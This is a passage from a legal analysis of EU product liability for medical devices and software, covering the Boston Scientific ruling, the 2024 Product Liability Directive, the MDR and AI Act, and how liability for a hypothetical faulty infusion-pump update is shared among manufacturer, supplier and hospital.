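In July 2005 the company warned doctors that a component sealing the casing of two pacemaker models might gradually deteriorate, which could drain the battery early and stop the pacemaker without warning. It advised them to consider replacing the devices and offered new ones free. Two patients, B and W, had theirs replaced that autumn. The old pacemakers were destroyed before any expert had examined them, so nobody could say whether they had been faulty. The patients' health insurer, AOK Sachsen-Anhalt, sued for €2,655.38 and €5,914.07.

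The other claim concerned an implantable defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. A magnetic switch in this model could stick closed, and the device would then fail to recognise a life-threatening rhythm. The company recommended turning off the magnet function. A third patient, F, nevertheless had his device replaced, and his insurer claimed more than €20,000.

Boston Scientific argued in its defence that nobody had shown a defect in these particular devices. Germany's Bundesgerichtshof asked the EU court whether belonging to a suspect group was enough to make a device defective.

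The Court of Justice of the European Union held that once a potential defect is found in a group or production series of pacemakers or implantable defibrillators, a court may classify every device in it as defective without proof that the individual device is. Patients with these implants are especially vulnerable and depend on them to stay alive, so they are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety. A device lacks that safety if it has an abnormal potential to injure. The Court also interpreted damage broadly, so compensation must cover whatever is needed to restore the expected level of safety. For the pacemakers, this included the operations to replace them. For the defibrillators, the national court had to decide whether turning off the magnet function was sufficient.

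The Bundesgerichtshof applied the ruling in June 2015. According to the law firm Noerr's *Federal Court of Justice (also) rules on product liability for medical devices* (2015), the pacemakers were 17 to 20 times more likely than normal to fail, but only four of the 46,000 defibrillators, or one in 11,500, had failed. The German court treated replacing the pacemakers as necessary and sent the defibrillator case back for further findings.

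Sanchez-Graells objected in *Don't skip a beat* that manufacturers would pass on the cost in higher prices, which the poorest patients might be unable to afford. He also thought the Court had given the manufacturer's advice too much weight and the doctor's too little. If a doctor replaced a defibrillator when the manufacturer had recommended only turning off a function, and a court found the operation unnecessary, the doctor could be liable. Doctors would then have a reason to follow the manufacturer's recommendation even when they disagreed with it.

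The Court's reasoning seems to fit software even better than hardware. A seal may deteriorate in one pacemaker and last for decades in another, so the pacemakers shared only a risk of failure. Every pump that runs the March update has the same code, so if one test pump turns 2.5 into 25, every other pump with the same hardware and settings should do so too. The relevant group would then be the pumps running that version, regardless of when they were made. A patient could rely on her pump's membership of that group even if a technician had reinstalled the old software before an expert could examine the pump.

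There are two difficulties with applying the ruling to a bedside pump. First, Noerr doubted that it extends beyond implants, since the Bundesgerichtshof had asked only about implants and neither court elaborated on the point. Second, a hospital can replace a pump in a minute, without surgery. However, a patient on morphine is hardly less vulnerable than one with a pacemaker, and the Court based its reasoning on vulnerability and potential harm, not on whether the device is implanted.

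The ruling also relieves the patient only of proving the defect. For B and W, the damage was the operation itself, which was performed because of the suspicion about their pacemakers. A patient who claims that a pump gave her an overdose must still prove that she received one and that it injured her. Patients who used an updated pump without incident have no damage to claim for, because they needed no operation.

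The defibrillator case may matter more for implants that run on software. If the manufacturer can correct a pacemaker's code wirelessly during a clinic visit, a court will probably ask whether the correction is enough, just as the German court had to ask about the magnet function. The patient could recover the cost of surgery only if the update left the pacemaker less safe than she was entitled to expect.

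### Pumps sold from 9 December 2026

If the hospital buys an identical pump in January 2027 and in March the same update fails in the same way, the claim falls under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Several of the old disputes then no longer arise.

Software is a product under Article 4(1), whether it is stored on a device, accessed through the cloud or supplied as a service (recital 13). Anyone who develops a product is a manufacturer, so the developer of a stand-alone insulin app is strictly liable for defects in it, and the supplier of the pump's decimal routine is the manufacturer of a component. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its pump is liable for any defect in the software.

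The boundary drawn in Krone remains. The European Union does not count information as a product, including the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software", but it treats software as something that can cause damage "through its execution". A program that calculates a dose is therefore a product, while an e-book with a misprinted dosage table is not. An app that displays the same table is harder to classify, because the program runs perfectly and only its content is wrong.

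Article 6 limits the damage for which an injured person can claim:

- **Death and personal injury**, which now expressly include medically recognised psychological harm. It must affect the person's general state of health and may require therapy. If the nurse develops post-traumatic stress disorder after the overdose, she may have a claim of her own.
- **Damage to property**, but not to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for professional purposes.
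- **Destruction or corruption of data** that the person does not use for professional purposes. A diabetic could claim the cost of restoring years of glucose readings that an update wiped from her phone. A hospital could not claim for its patient records.

The patient can recover all her material losses, such as the cost of care and lost earnings, and compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it. Her health insurer can bring the claim if her rights have passed to it, as AOK did in Boston Scientific. The hospital cannot claim the cost of renting replacement pumps, because only natural persons have a claim under the directive and purely financial loss does not give rise to one.

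The 1985 Directive allowed member states to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. The 2024 Directive has no such provision. This change matters more for software than for most products because one faulty version can reach tens of thousands of devices overnight.

### How the device rules enter the test of defect

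The defect view applies most fully under the old law, where the MDR plays no formal part in deciding whether a product is defective. The 2024 Directive, however, refers to safety law in three places, which makes some of the manufacturer's breaches relevant to the patient's claim.

Article 7(1) widens the definition of a defect to cover products that lack the safety required by EU or national law, as well as those that lack the safety people are entitled to expect. Article 7(2) lists circumstances that a court must consider, including relevant product safety requirements, the specific needs of the intended users, and any recall or other safety intervention by an authority or a company. Under Article 10(2)(b), a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product does not comply with mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered. The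 manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

These provisions do not fit together perfectly. If a product is defective whenever it lacks the safety that the law requires, it is odd to treat a breach of a safety requirement as only one circumstance among many, or as creating only a rebuttable presumption. A sensible reading is that Article 7(1) concerns the level of safety the product actually provides, while Article 10(2)(b) also covers requirements whose breach merely suggests that something is unsafe. The European Union gives the example of a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its own operation. The missing log does not itself cause an injury, but it can prevent the injured person from finding out the cause.

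In the pump case, the court would have to consider the manufacturer's warning to stop using the pumps and any measure the competent authority ordered, but according to recital 34, such interventions do not in themselves create a presumption of defect. The court also may not find the March version defective merely because the manufacturer released a better one on 30 March. These rules protect careful manufacturers, which might otherwise hesitate to recall or correct a device for fear of losing later lawsuits.

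The presumption in Article 10(2)(b) is stronger, but its wording narrows it considerably. The requirement must be mandatory, so a manufacturer that ignores the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance or a voluntary technical standard does not trigger it by that alone. The requirement must also be aimed at the risk that injured the patient, a condition that resembles the German test for protective rules. And the claimant must show that *the product* fails to comply, whereas many of the MDR's duties concern the company. Applied to the pump sold in 2027, this gives roughly the following results:

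| Breach of the MDR | Does it trigger the presumption? |
|---|---|
| The pump delivers ten times the set dose (Annex I, section 21) | Yes |
| The pump neither prevents nor signals a dangerous dose (Annex I, section 21) | Yes |
| Nothing reduces the risk from a single fault (Annex I, section 17.1) | Probably, if she can show what an appropriate safeguard would have been |
| The manufacturer did not develop the software in line with the state of the art (Annex I, section 17.2) | Uncertain, because the rule appears among the product requirements but concerns a process |
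| The manufacturer did not control its supplier (Article 10(9)) | No |
| The manufacturer monitored the pump badly or reported late (Articles 83 and 87) | No |
| The declaration was out of date or the certificate had lapsed (Articles 19 and 56) | Probably not, since neither rule is aimed at dosing errors |

The presumption therefore gives Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja part of what they wanted, because a breach of the device rules helps the patient in every member state, without proof of carelessness. But of the four paragraphs they group under sole responsibility, only Article 10(1), on design and manufacture, leads to requirements for the product itself. The others impose duties to correct, report and cooperate. So the presumption applies to the manufacturer in its role as creator of the device, and hardly at all in its role as controller.

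The presumption may also be unnecessary for the pump's patient. To show that the pump breached section 21, she must prove that it delivered ten times the set dose, and a court that accepts this needs no presumption to call the pump defective. Proving a breach of a safety requirement is more useful when the failure is less obvious. Suppose a pump delivers 3.1 instead of 2.5 and a frail patient dies. The manufacturer could argue that no pump is perfectly accurate and that the public can expect nothing better. If the pump's own specification under the MDR allowed a deviation of only 5%, the family could point to the 24% deviation and rely on the presumption.

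Many requirements in Annex I are harder to use in this way because they allow some risk to remain. The claimant first has to show that a safer design was possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. This comes close to the inquiry into the manufacturer's choices that she was supposed to avoid under strict liability. Even when the presumption applies, it covers only the defect, so she must still establish causation, for which the directive has separate rules.

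### Whether compliance protects the manufacturer

A manufacturer that has fully complied with the MDR can still be liable. The public may be entitled to expect more safety than the law requires, and the court decides how much. A CE mark or a notified body's certificate is not a defence. According to recital 31, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by warning about it, so the pump would still be defective even if the manual told nurses to check the flow by eye.

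Article 11(1)(d) provides a defence where the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements, but the European Union explains that compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. The defence would apply if a law required an alarm threshold for the pump that turned out to be too high and barred the manufacturer from setting a lower one. Annex I of the MDR mostly sets goals and leaves the design to the manufacturer, and nothing in the MDR caused the decimal point to be misread.

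Compliance matters more where no product can be perfect. Every program that looks for tumours in scans misses some, as does every radiologist, so a patient cannot prove a defect merely by showing that the program missed hers. The court needs a standard, and the obvious one is the performance that the manufacturer documented in its clinical evaluation under the MDR. If the program was supposed to find 94% of tumours of that kind and does, the manufacturer has a good argument that it is not defective. If it finds only 80% in practice, the patient has a good argument that it is defective.

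The claim that liability follows the defect and not the breach is therefore truer of some software than of others. Anyone can see that a tenfold overdose from the pump is unsafe, but it may be impossible to say what counts as a defect in diagnostic software without using the device rules. If so, the patient again has to argue about whether the manufacturer met those rules.

The remaining defences in Article 11(1) give the manufacturer of the 2027 pump little help. It cannot deny that it placed the pump on the market. It can no longer argue that the defect arose later, because Article 11(2) removes that defence for updates within its control. The defence based on the state of scientific and technical knowledge remains, but the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible. That test now covers the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so the manufacturer has to keep up with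 new knowledge after the sale. Under Article 18, member states may keep existing rules that deny this defence altogether or, for specific categories of products, introduce new ones. The defences for component manufacturers and for people who modify a product do not apply to the pump's manufacturer.

### Time limits

Under Article 16 of the European Union's directive, the patient has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The pump's field safety notice may well start this period, provided she or her family learn of it.

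A second period, of ten years, starts when the individual product goes on the market, even if it has not yet injured anyone. When the period ends, the right to compensation expires unless the injured person has already sued. The 1985 Directive has the same limit, so for the 2023 pump the right ends in 2033. If the pump injures a patient in 2034, that patient has no claim under the directive. A substantial modification restarts the period.

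The 2024 Directive extends the limit to 25 years where a personal injury was latent and the victim could not sue in time. Software that plans radiotherapy might cause such an injury, though an infusion pump rarely would. If the software sets the dose slightly too high, the resulting cancer may appear 15 years later, after the claim would have expired under the old law.

The manufacturer's duty to keep the technical file ends ten years after the last sale, so a patient's evidence may be gone while she can still sue. Suppose a manufacturer sells its last radiotherapy system of a given model in 2030, and a patient treated on that machine discovers her cancer in 2048. She can sue until 2055, but the manufacturer was free to destroy the file in 2040.

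Fault-based liability matters again after these periods expire. Article 2(4) of the 2024 Directive preserves such claims, and under § 199(2) of the German Civil Code a claim for bodily injury can last for up to 30 years. A patient hurt in 2034 by the pump from 2023 could still argue that the manufacturer had been careless, and to support that argument she would want to know which of its duties it had breached.

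### National laws on the eve of the changeover

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt national laws implementing the directive. Article 3 forbids them to offer more or less protection than the directive provides, so these laws should be largely alike. They will differ mainly on matters the directive leaves open, such as compensation for pain and suffering, the standard of proof, and the defence based on scientific knowledge.

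The German government chose to replace the Product Liability Act of 1989 entirely (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Parliament held the first reading on 4 March 2026, and its legal affairs committee heard experts in April. According to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), the act was due to take effect on 9 December. On 19 June, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) still described the text as a government draft in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026). It welcomed the absence of additional national rules but criticised the wider scope, including the coverage of software. In an April presentation, the German medical technology association BVMed (2026) said that easier access to collective lawsuits and the spread of outside litigation funding increase device companies'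 risk.

Denmark also opted for a new act. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the Ministry of Justice published a draft bill for public comment. Medicoindustrien, the Danish device industry's association, replied in February that the proposed rules would largely cover its members' digital products and software functions (*Høringssvar vedr. høring over forslag til lov om produktansvar*, 2026). Finland chose to amend its existing law. On 2 February, a working group of its Ministry of Justice proposed changes to the Product Liability Act and the Consumer Protection Act (Päivärinne and Kaipomäki, *Arbetsgruppens betänkande om produktansvar*, 2026).

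The timing matters to patients because a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company. If a state missed the deadline, a patient injured by a pump sold there in January 2027 would have to sue the manufacturer under the old national act. The court would have to interpret that act in line with the 2024 Directive as far as its wording allowed. A judge could probably read "movable" to include software, but would find it much harder to read a presumption of defect or a 25-year time limit into an act that contains neither. The patient might then have to claim any compensation lost as a result from the state.

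## The view that responsibility is shared with hospitals, suppliers and others

The patient's claims so far have mostly been against the pump's manufacturer, but others also contributed to her overdose. A supplier wrote the decimal routine, the hospital's technicians installed it overnight, and the ward staff noticed nothing for forty minutes. EU law also names several companies that an injured person can sue alongside the manufacturer.

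Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's own reasoning gives some support to sharing responsibility. They want the duty to fall on whoever can prevent the harm, and here the hospital could have prevented it too. A technician could have run water through one updated pump at 2.5 millilitres an hour for ten minutes and seen about 4.2 millilitres come out instead of 0.4. The hospital could then have kept the update off its other pumps.

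### Companies liable alongside the manufacturer

Under Article 8 of the European Union's 2024 Directive, the following can be liable for a defective product without having been careless:

| Who | When |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer of a component | The component made the product defective, and the product's manufacturer had built it in or agreed to it |
| Importer | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
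| Authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider, such as a warehouse that packs and dispatches goods for others | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has neither an importer nor a representative there |
| Distributor | The patient cannot identify any liable company in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request |
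| Anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control | They then supply the modified product or put it into service |

Importers could already be sued under the 1985 Directive, which treated them as producers. In Boston Scientific, the insurers sued the company that had imported the implants into Germany.

The authorised representative is a new addition to product liability law. Under Article 11(5) of the MDR, it is jointly liable with a manufacturer outside the EU only if the manufacturer has not complied with Article 10. The MDR therefore links compensation to a breach of the manufacturer's duties only to make the representative liable as well.

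The 2024 Directive does not require such a breach. If a manufacturer in Japan sells the pump in 2027, the patient can sue its European representative on the same basis as the manufacturer. The Commission's plan to delete Article 11(5) would therefore matter mainly for older devices, which fall under the 1985 Directive, because that directive does not make representatives liable.

Member states cannot add to the list of liable parties. Denmark made intermediaries in the distribution chain liable on the same terms as manufacturers, and in 2007 the EU Court of Justice ruled that this broke the 1985 Directive. Notified bodies are not on the list, so a claim against one depends on national law, as in Schmitt.

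### The supplier that wrote the code

The patient can sue the supplier of the decimal routine directly, as a component manufacturer. The supplier might reply that it delivered only source code, which is not a product, but this defence is weak because running the code caused her injury.

Article 11(1)(f) gives a component manufacturer a better defence, because it is not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the whole product or to the instructions it received. For example, the specification might have required the supplier to pass on the rate in tenths of a millilitre, while the manufacturer's own motor control read it in whole millilitres. The supplier's routine would correctly turn 2.5 into 25 tenths, and the motor would deliver 25 millilitres. The supplier would then have a defence, and the manufacturer would be liable to the patient. Because the patient cannot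 know in advance whose code was wrong, she has a good reason to sue the manufacturer first.

Responsibility is harder to assign when patients combine finished products from different companies. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. Jendle, Adolfsson and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative commentary about interoperability in medical devices and data*, counted at least ten continuous glucose sensors and fifteen insulin pumps on most developed markets, though not all of them work together. The group, mostly diabetes specialists, asked who is liable when a combination malfunctions and how to determine this, but did not answer.

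The 2024 Directive partly addresses who is liable when an insulin pump uses another company's sensor. According to recital 18, the pump's manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. But if it presents the sensor as part of its own product, it is liable for the sensor too. Even with an open interface, the pump itself may be defective, because a court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products on it. A pump that doses on an impossible glucose reading may therefore be unsafe even though the sensor produced the error.

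### Becoming a manufacturer by altering a device

Article 16(1) of the MDR transfers the manufacturer's obligations to other people in three situations:

- They sell a device under their own name or trademark, unless they have agreed with the manufacturer that the label will identify it and that it will remain responsible.
- They change the intended purpose of a device that is already on the market.
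- They modify such a device in a way that may affect its compliance.

Translating the instructions does not count as a modification, and neither does changing the outer packaging under controlled conditions. These rules cover obligations to regulators, but the 2024 Directive has corresponding rules for damages. It treats anyone who puts their name on a product, or substantially modifies it outside the original manufacturer's control, as its manufacturer.

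A hospital can therefore become a manufacturer. Ampovska's *From user to manufacturer* (August 2026) examines when this happens with devices that use artificial intelligence. In her hypothetical example, a hospital buys a CE-marked system that finds lung nodules on CT scans. Its radiologists worry that the system performs poorly on their elderly, high-risk patients, so they retrain it on 5,000 local scans and put it back into use. Six months later it misses a nodule in a 72-year-old, whose cancer progresses undetected.

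Ampovska concludes that the hospital is liable as a manufacturer, without proof of fault, because it made a change that the original risk assessment had not foreseen and that increased the risk. The hospital could escape liability under Article 11(1)(g) by proving that the defect related to a part of the product that its modification had not affected. In her example it cannot, because the retraining introduced the bias. The defence would rarely help after retraining, which can alter the behaviour of a whole model and make it difficult to identify a part that stayed the same. By contrast, a hospital that replaces a pump's battery can point to the untouched software.

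Under Recital 40, a product that someone has substantially modified through software counts as newly supplied or put into service when the change is made. This rule also applies if the hospital objects that it was already using the system and so never supplied it to anyone or put it into service.

It is less clear how large a change has to be. The directive uses the threshold in product safety law and applies its own definition only where that law sets none. Ampovska finds two thresholds in safety law. Under the MDR, a change qualifies if it may affect compliance. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which mainly concerns consumer goods, a change qualifies only if the risk assessment did not foresee it, it creates or increases a hazard, and it is not the consumer's own. She applies the second test, although it is not obvious that a regulation on consumer safety should govern a hospital's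 CT software.

Retraining would probably meet either test, but smaller changes might not. If technicians install an antivirus program on the computer that runs the nodule system, they may affect the system's compliance without making it more dangerous. The hospital could then become a manufacturer under the MDR's threshold, but probably not under the consumer test. Similar doubts arose in Germany, where the European Justice Forum, a lobby group, wanted the new product liability act to cover only changes that increase the risk "significantly" because it feared the act would otherwise cover small software updates.

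Ampovska also distinguishes changing a device from using it differently. A doctor who uses the nodule system on children, for whom the manufacturer did not intend it, has not modified it, so national malpractice law applies. This is convincing, but she concludes that a hospital can also cross the threshold by integrating a system into its clinical work in ways that alter the system's safety. That would make some hospitals manufacturers without any change to the product, which is hard to reconcile with her requirement of an actual transformation.

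The hospital in the pump case did not become a manufacturer under the directive either, because the update it installed was within the manufacturer's control.

### The hospital as a user of defective equipment

A hospital that only uses a device is outside EU product liability law, but it may still have to pay compensation. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice's *Centre hospitalier universitaire de Besançon v Thomas Dutrueux* (2011). In October 2000, 13-year-old Thomas Dutrueux was burned during surgery at Besançon's university hospital because the temperature control of a heated mattress was defective. French case law requires public hospitals to compensate patients injured by faulty equipment even if the hospital was not at fault. An administrative court ordered the hospital to pay €9,000 to Dutrueux and €5,974.99 to his health insurance fund.

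The hospital argued that the 1985 Directive ruled this out because the manufacturer of the mattress was known and only the manufacturer could be liable for damages. The Court rejected that argument.

The Court reasoned that the directive governs the companies that make and market a product and lists them exhaustively. A hospital that treats a patient with equipment it has bought is not one of them, and it does not supply the mattress to the patient. France could therefore make hospitals strictly liable, although Denmark could not do the same to distributors, on the condition that both the patient and the hospital could still bring a claim against the manufacturer under the directive. The hospital's liability then adds to the manufacturer's and can only improve the patient's protection.

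The mattress case closely resembles the pump case, since in both a control mechanism failed and the patient could do nothing about it. If the pump patient had been treated in a French public hospital, she could claim from the hospital without proving that the technicians or the nurse had been careless. In a country without such a rule, she would have to prove fault or rely on a contract.

The Dutrueux ruling will probably remain good law under the 2024 Directive, because the Court based its answer on who the earlier directive covered, and the new text still does not list users among the liable parties. A hospital could argue otherwise, since the new text preserves only national claims on grounds "other than the defectiveness of a product", and the French rule depends on equipment failure.

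A different rule applies to a hospital that makes a product itself. The Court of Justice distinguished Dutrueux from Veedfald, an earlier case in which a Danish hospital was both the service provider and the producer of a defective fluid for flushing a donor kidney. Under the 2024 Directive, anyone who develops a product for their own use is a manufacturer, so a hospital that writes its own dosing program is in the same position as the hospital in Veedfald.

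Where national law requires fault, the patient would look for it in how the hospital managed its pumps. According to Ampovska, hospitals are responsible for choosing devices, training staff and organising supervision, separately from the individual clinician's responsibility for treatment. The court might ask whether the hospital followed the manufacturer's installation instructions, whether it should have tested one pump first, and whether it had adequate rules for monitoring patients on morphine. The patient's strongest argument is probably that nobody noticed the problem for forty minutes.

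### Clinicians who rely on software

A nurse who types the right number into a pump and sees it on the screen is hardly careless in trusting the pump. A doctor who acts on a program's diagnosis bears more responsibility, because the doctor decides whether to follow the program's advice.

Two medical reviews from April 2026 put much of the responsibility on doctors. In *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues (2026) write that physicians are ultimately responsible for using AI in medicine and need suitable training. In *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, Prunoiu, Juverdeanu and colleagues (2026) write that if the software only supports a decision, the doctor who approves the result bears the risk of liability, but if a surgical robot operates autonomously and its software configuration is defective, the developer would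 probably be responsible.

The doctor's "ultimate responsibility" is a duty to the patient and does not release the manufacturer from liability. A doctor's own liability normally depends on whether a competent colleague would have acted in the same way, so she can rely on a wrong result from the device without being negligent, and can be negligent if she ignores a correct one.

A careful doctor should at least know what the manufacturer intended the software for. Agkatsev and colleagues mention icobrain, a program for monitoring brain scans, whose tumour module is currently meant only for research. A doctor who relied on that module to treat a patient would find it hard to blame the manufacturer.

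A doctor should also know how well the software performs on the type of case in front of her. Prunoiu and colleagues report that Watson for Oncology, an older IBM program, agreed with doctors' practice about 89% of the time for breast cancer but only 58% for stomach cancer. Disagreement does not show that the program was wrong, but a doctor who knew these figures would have had more reason to check its advice on stomach cancer.

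Such checking has a practical limit. The same program took 40 seconds to produce a recommendation, while a panel of specialists took 12 to 20 minutes. The software saves no time if doctors have to repeat the panel's work for every patient, but if they don't, they will approve some errors they had no realistic chance of catching. This weakens the case for shifting responsibility to clinicians, particularly when the manufacturer sells the software as a way to save their time or find what they miss.

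### Dividing 100,000 euros

When several companies are liable for the same damage under the directive, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable. The patient can claim the full amount from any one of them, but she cannot collect it twice. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the others under Article 14. National law governs this right of recourse. The 1985 Directive also provided for joint and several liability, so the patient with the 2023 pump benefits from it too.

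Suppose that a pump sold in January 2027 causes the patient brain damage and, for simplicity, that a court assesses her damages at €100,000. She sues only the manufacturer, proves her case and receives the full amount.

The manufacturer then claims against the supplier. The court finds that the supplier wrote the fault and that the manufacturer would have discovered it with a simple test, and it attributes 60% to the supplier and 40% to the manufacturer. The supplier reimburses €60,000, which leaves the manufacturer with a cost of €40,000. With different facts, the final shares could be as follows:

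| Situation | Patient receives | Manufacturer bears | Supplier bears | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier and manufacturer both contributed | €100,000 | €40,000 | €60,000 | €0 |
| Supplier only followed the manufacturer's faulty specification | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Supplier is insolvent and pays nothing | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Supplier is a small company with a valid waiver | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 | €0 |
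| Hospital was also careless, and national law allows a contribution claim | €100,000 | €30,000 | €50,000 | €20,000 |

The percentages are invented, but the patient's column follows from the directive, provided the manufacturer can pay. Under Article 13(1), a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to her. The hospital is a third party, so even if the ward staff should have noticed the overdose after ten minutes, the manufacturer cannot deduct the hospital's share from what it owes her. It can only try to recover €20,000 from the hospital afterwards, if national law allows this.

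Under Article 13(2), by contrast, a court may reduce or refuse a patient's compensation if her own carelessness contributed to the harm. A sedated hospital patient is unlikely to be at fault. People who operate their own devices, such as a diabetic who ignores the pump's instructions, are at greater risk of losing some or all of their compensation.

The waiver in the fourth row is new. Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product has no recourse against that supplier if it waived the right by contract and the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. EU law generally defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and either annual turnover or a balance sheet total of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a large group cannot obtain the protection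 through a small subsidiary. The EU justifies the rule on the grounds that software innovation needs it and that the manufacturer of the whole product is liable for its components anyway.

The waiver does not bind the patient. She can still sue the small supplier for the whole €100,000, and the directive has no express rule on who should bear the cost if she does. With the same 60:40 division, the supplier could recover €40,000 from the manufacturer but might be left with the other €60,000, which is what the waiver was meant to prevent. A careful supplier would therefore also ask the manufacturer to promise to reimburse it for any patient's claim.

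### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does more than the MDR to share regulatory duties between the manufacturer and the hospital. It covers the lung nodule system but not the infusion pump, which contains no AI.

The Act's main roles are the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*, the provider will usually be the device manufacturer, even if another company developed the AI. The deployer is the hospital as an institution, not the individual doctor. The firm notes that the MDR, by contrast, imposes no regulatory duties on users.

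For high-risk systems, the duties divide roughly as follows:

| Matter | Manufacturer as provider | Hospital as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Explains the system's abilities and limits | Uses the system as instructed |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand and override it | Assigns people with the training and authority to do so |
| Data | Controls the quality of the training data | Checks that the data it enters are suitable, where it controls them |
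| Records | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs under its control |
| Serious incidents | Reports to the authority | Informs the provider and the authority |

Under the AI Act, a device that is an AI system, or that uses one as a safety component, is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment. The nodule system is in class IIb, so it is high-risk. If the hospital substantially modifies it by retraining, the hospital becomes the provider. The Act has its own test for substantial modification, which depends on whether the provider had planned the change in the original conformity assessment. The same retraining could therefore count as a substantial modification under one law but not another.

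The AI Act does not itself entitle a patient to damages when a deployer breaches its duties. However, Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's argument about broken rules also applies to hospitals. If a hospital let untrained staff supervise the nodule system, a Danish judge could treat that as evidence of carelessness.

These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, will now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The rules for uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as recruitment, will apply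 from 2 December 2027. Lawyers call these systems "stand-alone", but a diagnostic app that is a medical device in its own right falls under the 2028 date.

The Omnibus also reduced the duties. Hospitals and other deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support them in learning about it. The Commission can limit particular AI Act duties where the MDR already gives equivalent protection. AI that only makes a device more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, but the law firm Taylor Wessing says it is still high-risk if its failure would endanger health.

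The European Commission's proposed reform of the device rules would move the MDR to a different part of the AI Act's first annex, so that most of the Act would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission would have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules under the MDR. Parliament supported a similar move during the Omnibus negotiations, but the Council's preference for parallel rules prevailed in May 2026.

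Specialists disagree about whether that settled the matter. The law firm Gleiss Lutz concluded that the broad exemption for medical devices will not happen. MedTech Europe, the device industry association, called the revision of the MDR the "critical vehicle" for the concerns the Omnibus had left unresolved. Legislators are still considering the revision and could reopen the question. If they adopted the Commission's version, hospitals could lose most of their duties as deployers before those duties took effect, and the device rules would again put nearly all the regulatory burden on the manufacturer.

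### Whom the patient has to sue

Defenders of sole responsibility can accept nearly all of this. Their best reply is that sharing determines who finally pays, which the companies can settle among themselves after the patient is compensated. She needs to sue only the manufacturer, which owes her the full amount even if the supplier wrote the fault or the hospital failed to notice it. In Dutrueux, the hospital had to pay, but the Court held that both the patient and the hospital must be able to claim against the manufacturer.

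This reply describes well what the patient has to do, but it understates her options. She can also sue the supplier, the importer and, in France, the hospital, which matters if the manufacturer is abroad or insolvent. The reply also applies only if the device was defective. If the pump had worked perfectly and a technician had entered the wrong drug concentration during set-up, the manufacturer would probably owe her nothing, and her claim would be against the hospital.

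## The view that patients may go unpaid, whoever is responsible on paper

The right to claim the full amount from the manufacturer helps the patient only if she can prove her case. On this view, the rules of evidence matter more than who is responsible. If nobody outside the manufacturer can find out why a program failed, the manufacturer can be responsible under every law described so far and still pay nothing. With some medical AI, there may not even be a defect or carelessness to find.

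### Who holds the evidence about the pump

The patient in the pump example is lucky that the manufacturer measured the overdose and told every hospital about it. If it had kept the result to itself and blamed the nurse, the patient's evidence would be her medical records, the nurse's statement that she typed 2.5 millilitres an hour, and perhaps the syringe. At 25 millilitres an hour, the pump would have delivered about 17 millilitres from the syringe in forty minutes instead of 1.7. That would prove an overdose, but not whether the software or the nurse caused it.

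The hospital has the pump and its log, but may need the manufacturer's help to interpret the log. The manufacturer has the source code, the supplier's specification, the test records and the complaints from other hospitals. The patient can ask the competent authority for some of these documents, within the limits described earlier.

According to Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, a Danish claimant can prove the link between a defect and an injury directly, for example from log files, or indirectly, from the circumstances. The treacle and peat cases described earlier show how much indirect proof depends on ruling out other causes. The farmer could point to the cattle that had not eaten the treacle, and he showed that he had not overfed his animals. The producer offered no other explanation. In the peat case, both sides agreed that a lack of oxygen had distorted the roses, but the grower's only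 evidence linking this to the peat was the improvement after he changed it.

The patient on the pump should therefore look for a comparison like the farmer's. She has a strong case if twelve pumps on the ward had the update, twelve did not, and only the updated ones emptied their syringes too fast. If she can show only that the overdoses stopped after the technicians reinstalled the old version, her case is closer to the rose grower's, because the ward may also have changed its nurses, syringes or drug supplier that week.

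Courts in other countries also accept indirect proof. The European Commission's *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws* (2018), a report on how the 1985 Directive had worked, describes a rider whose front brakes seized without warning on a two-year-old, well-maintained motorbike. He did not have to explain how the defect arose. The court inferred that his brakes were defective because other bikes of the same type did not have the problem.

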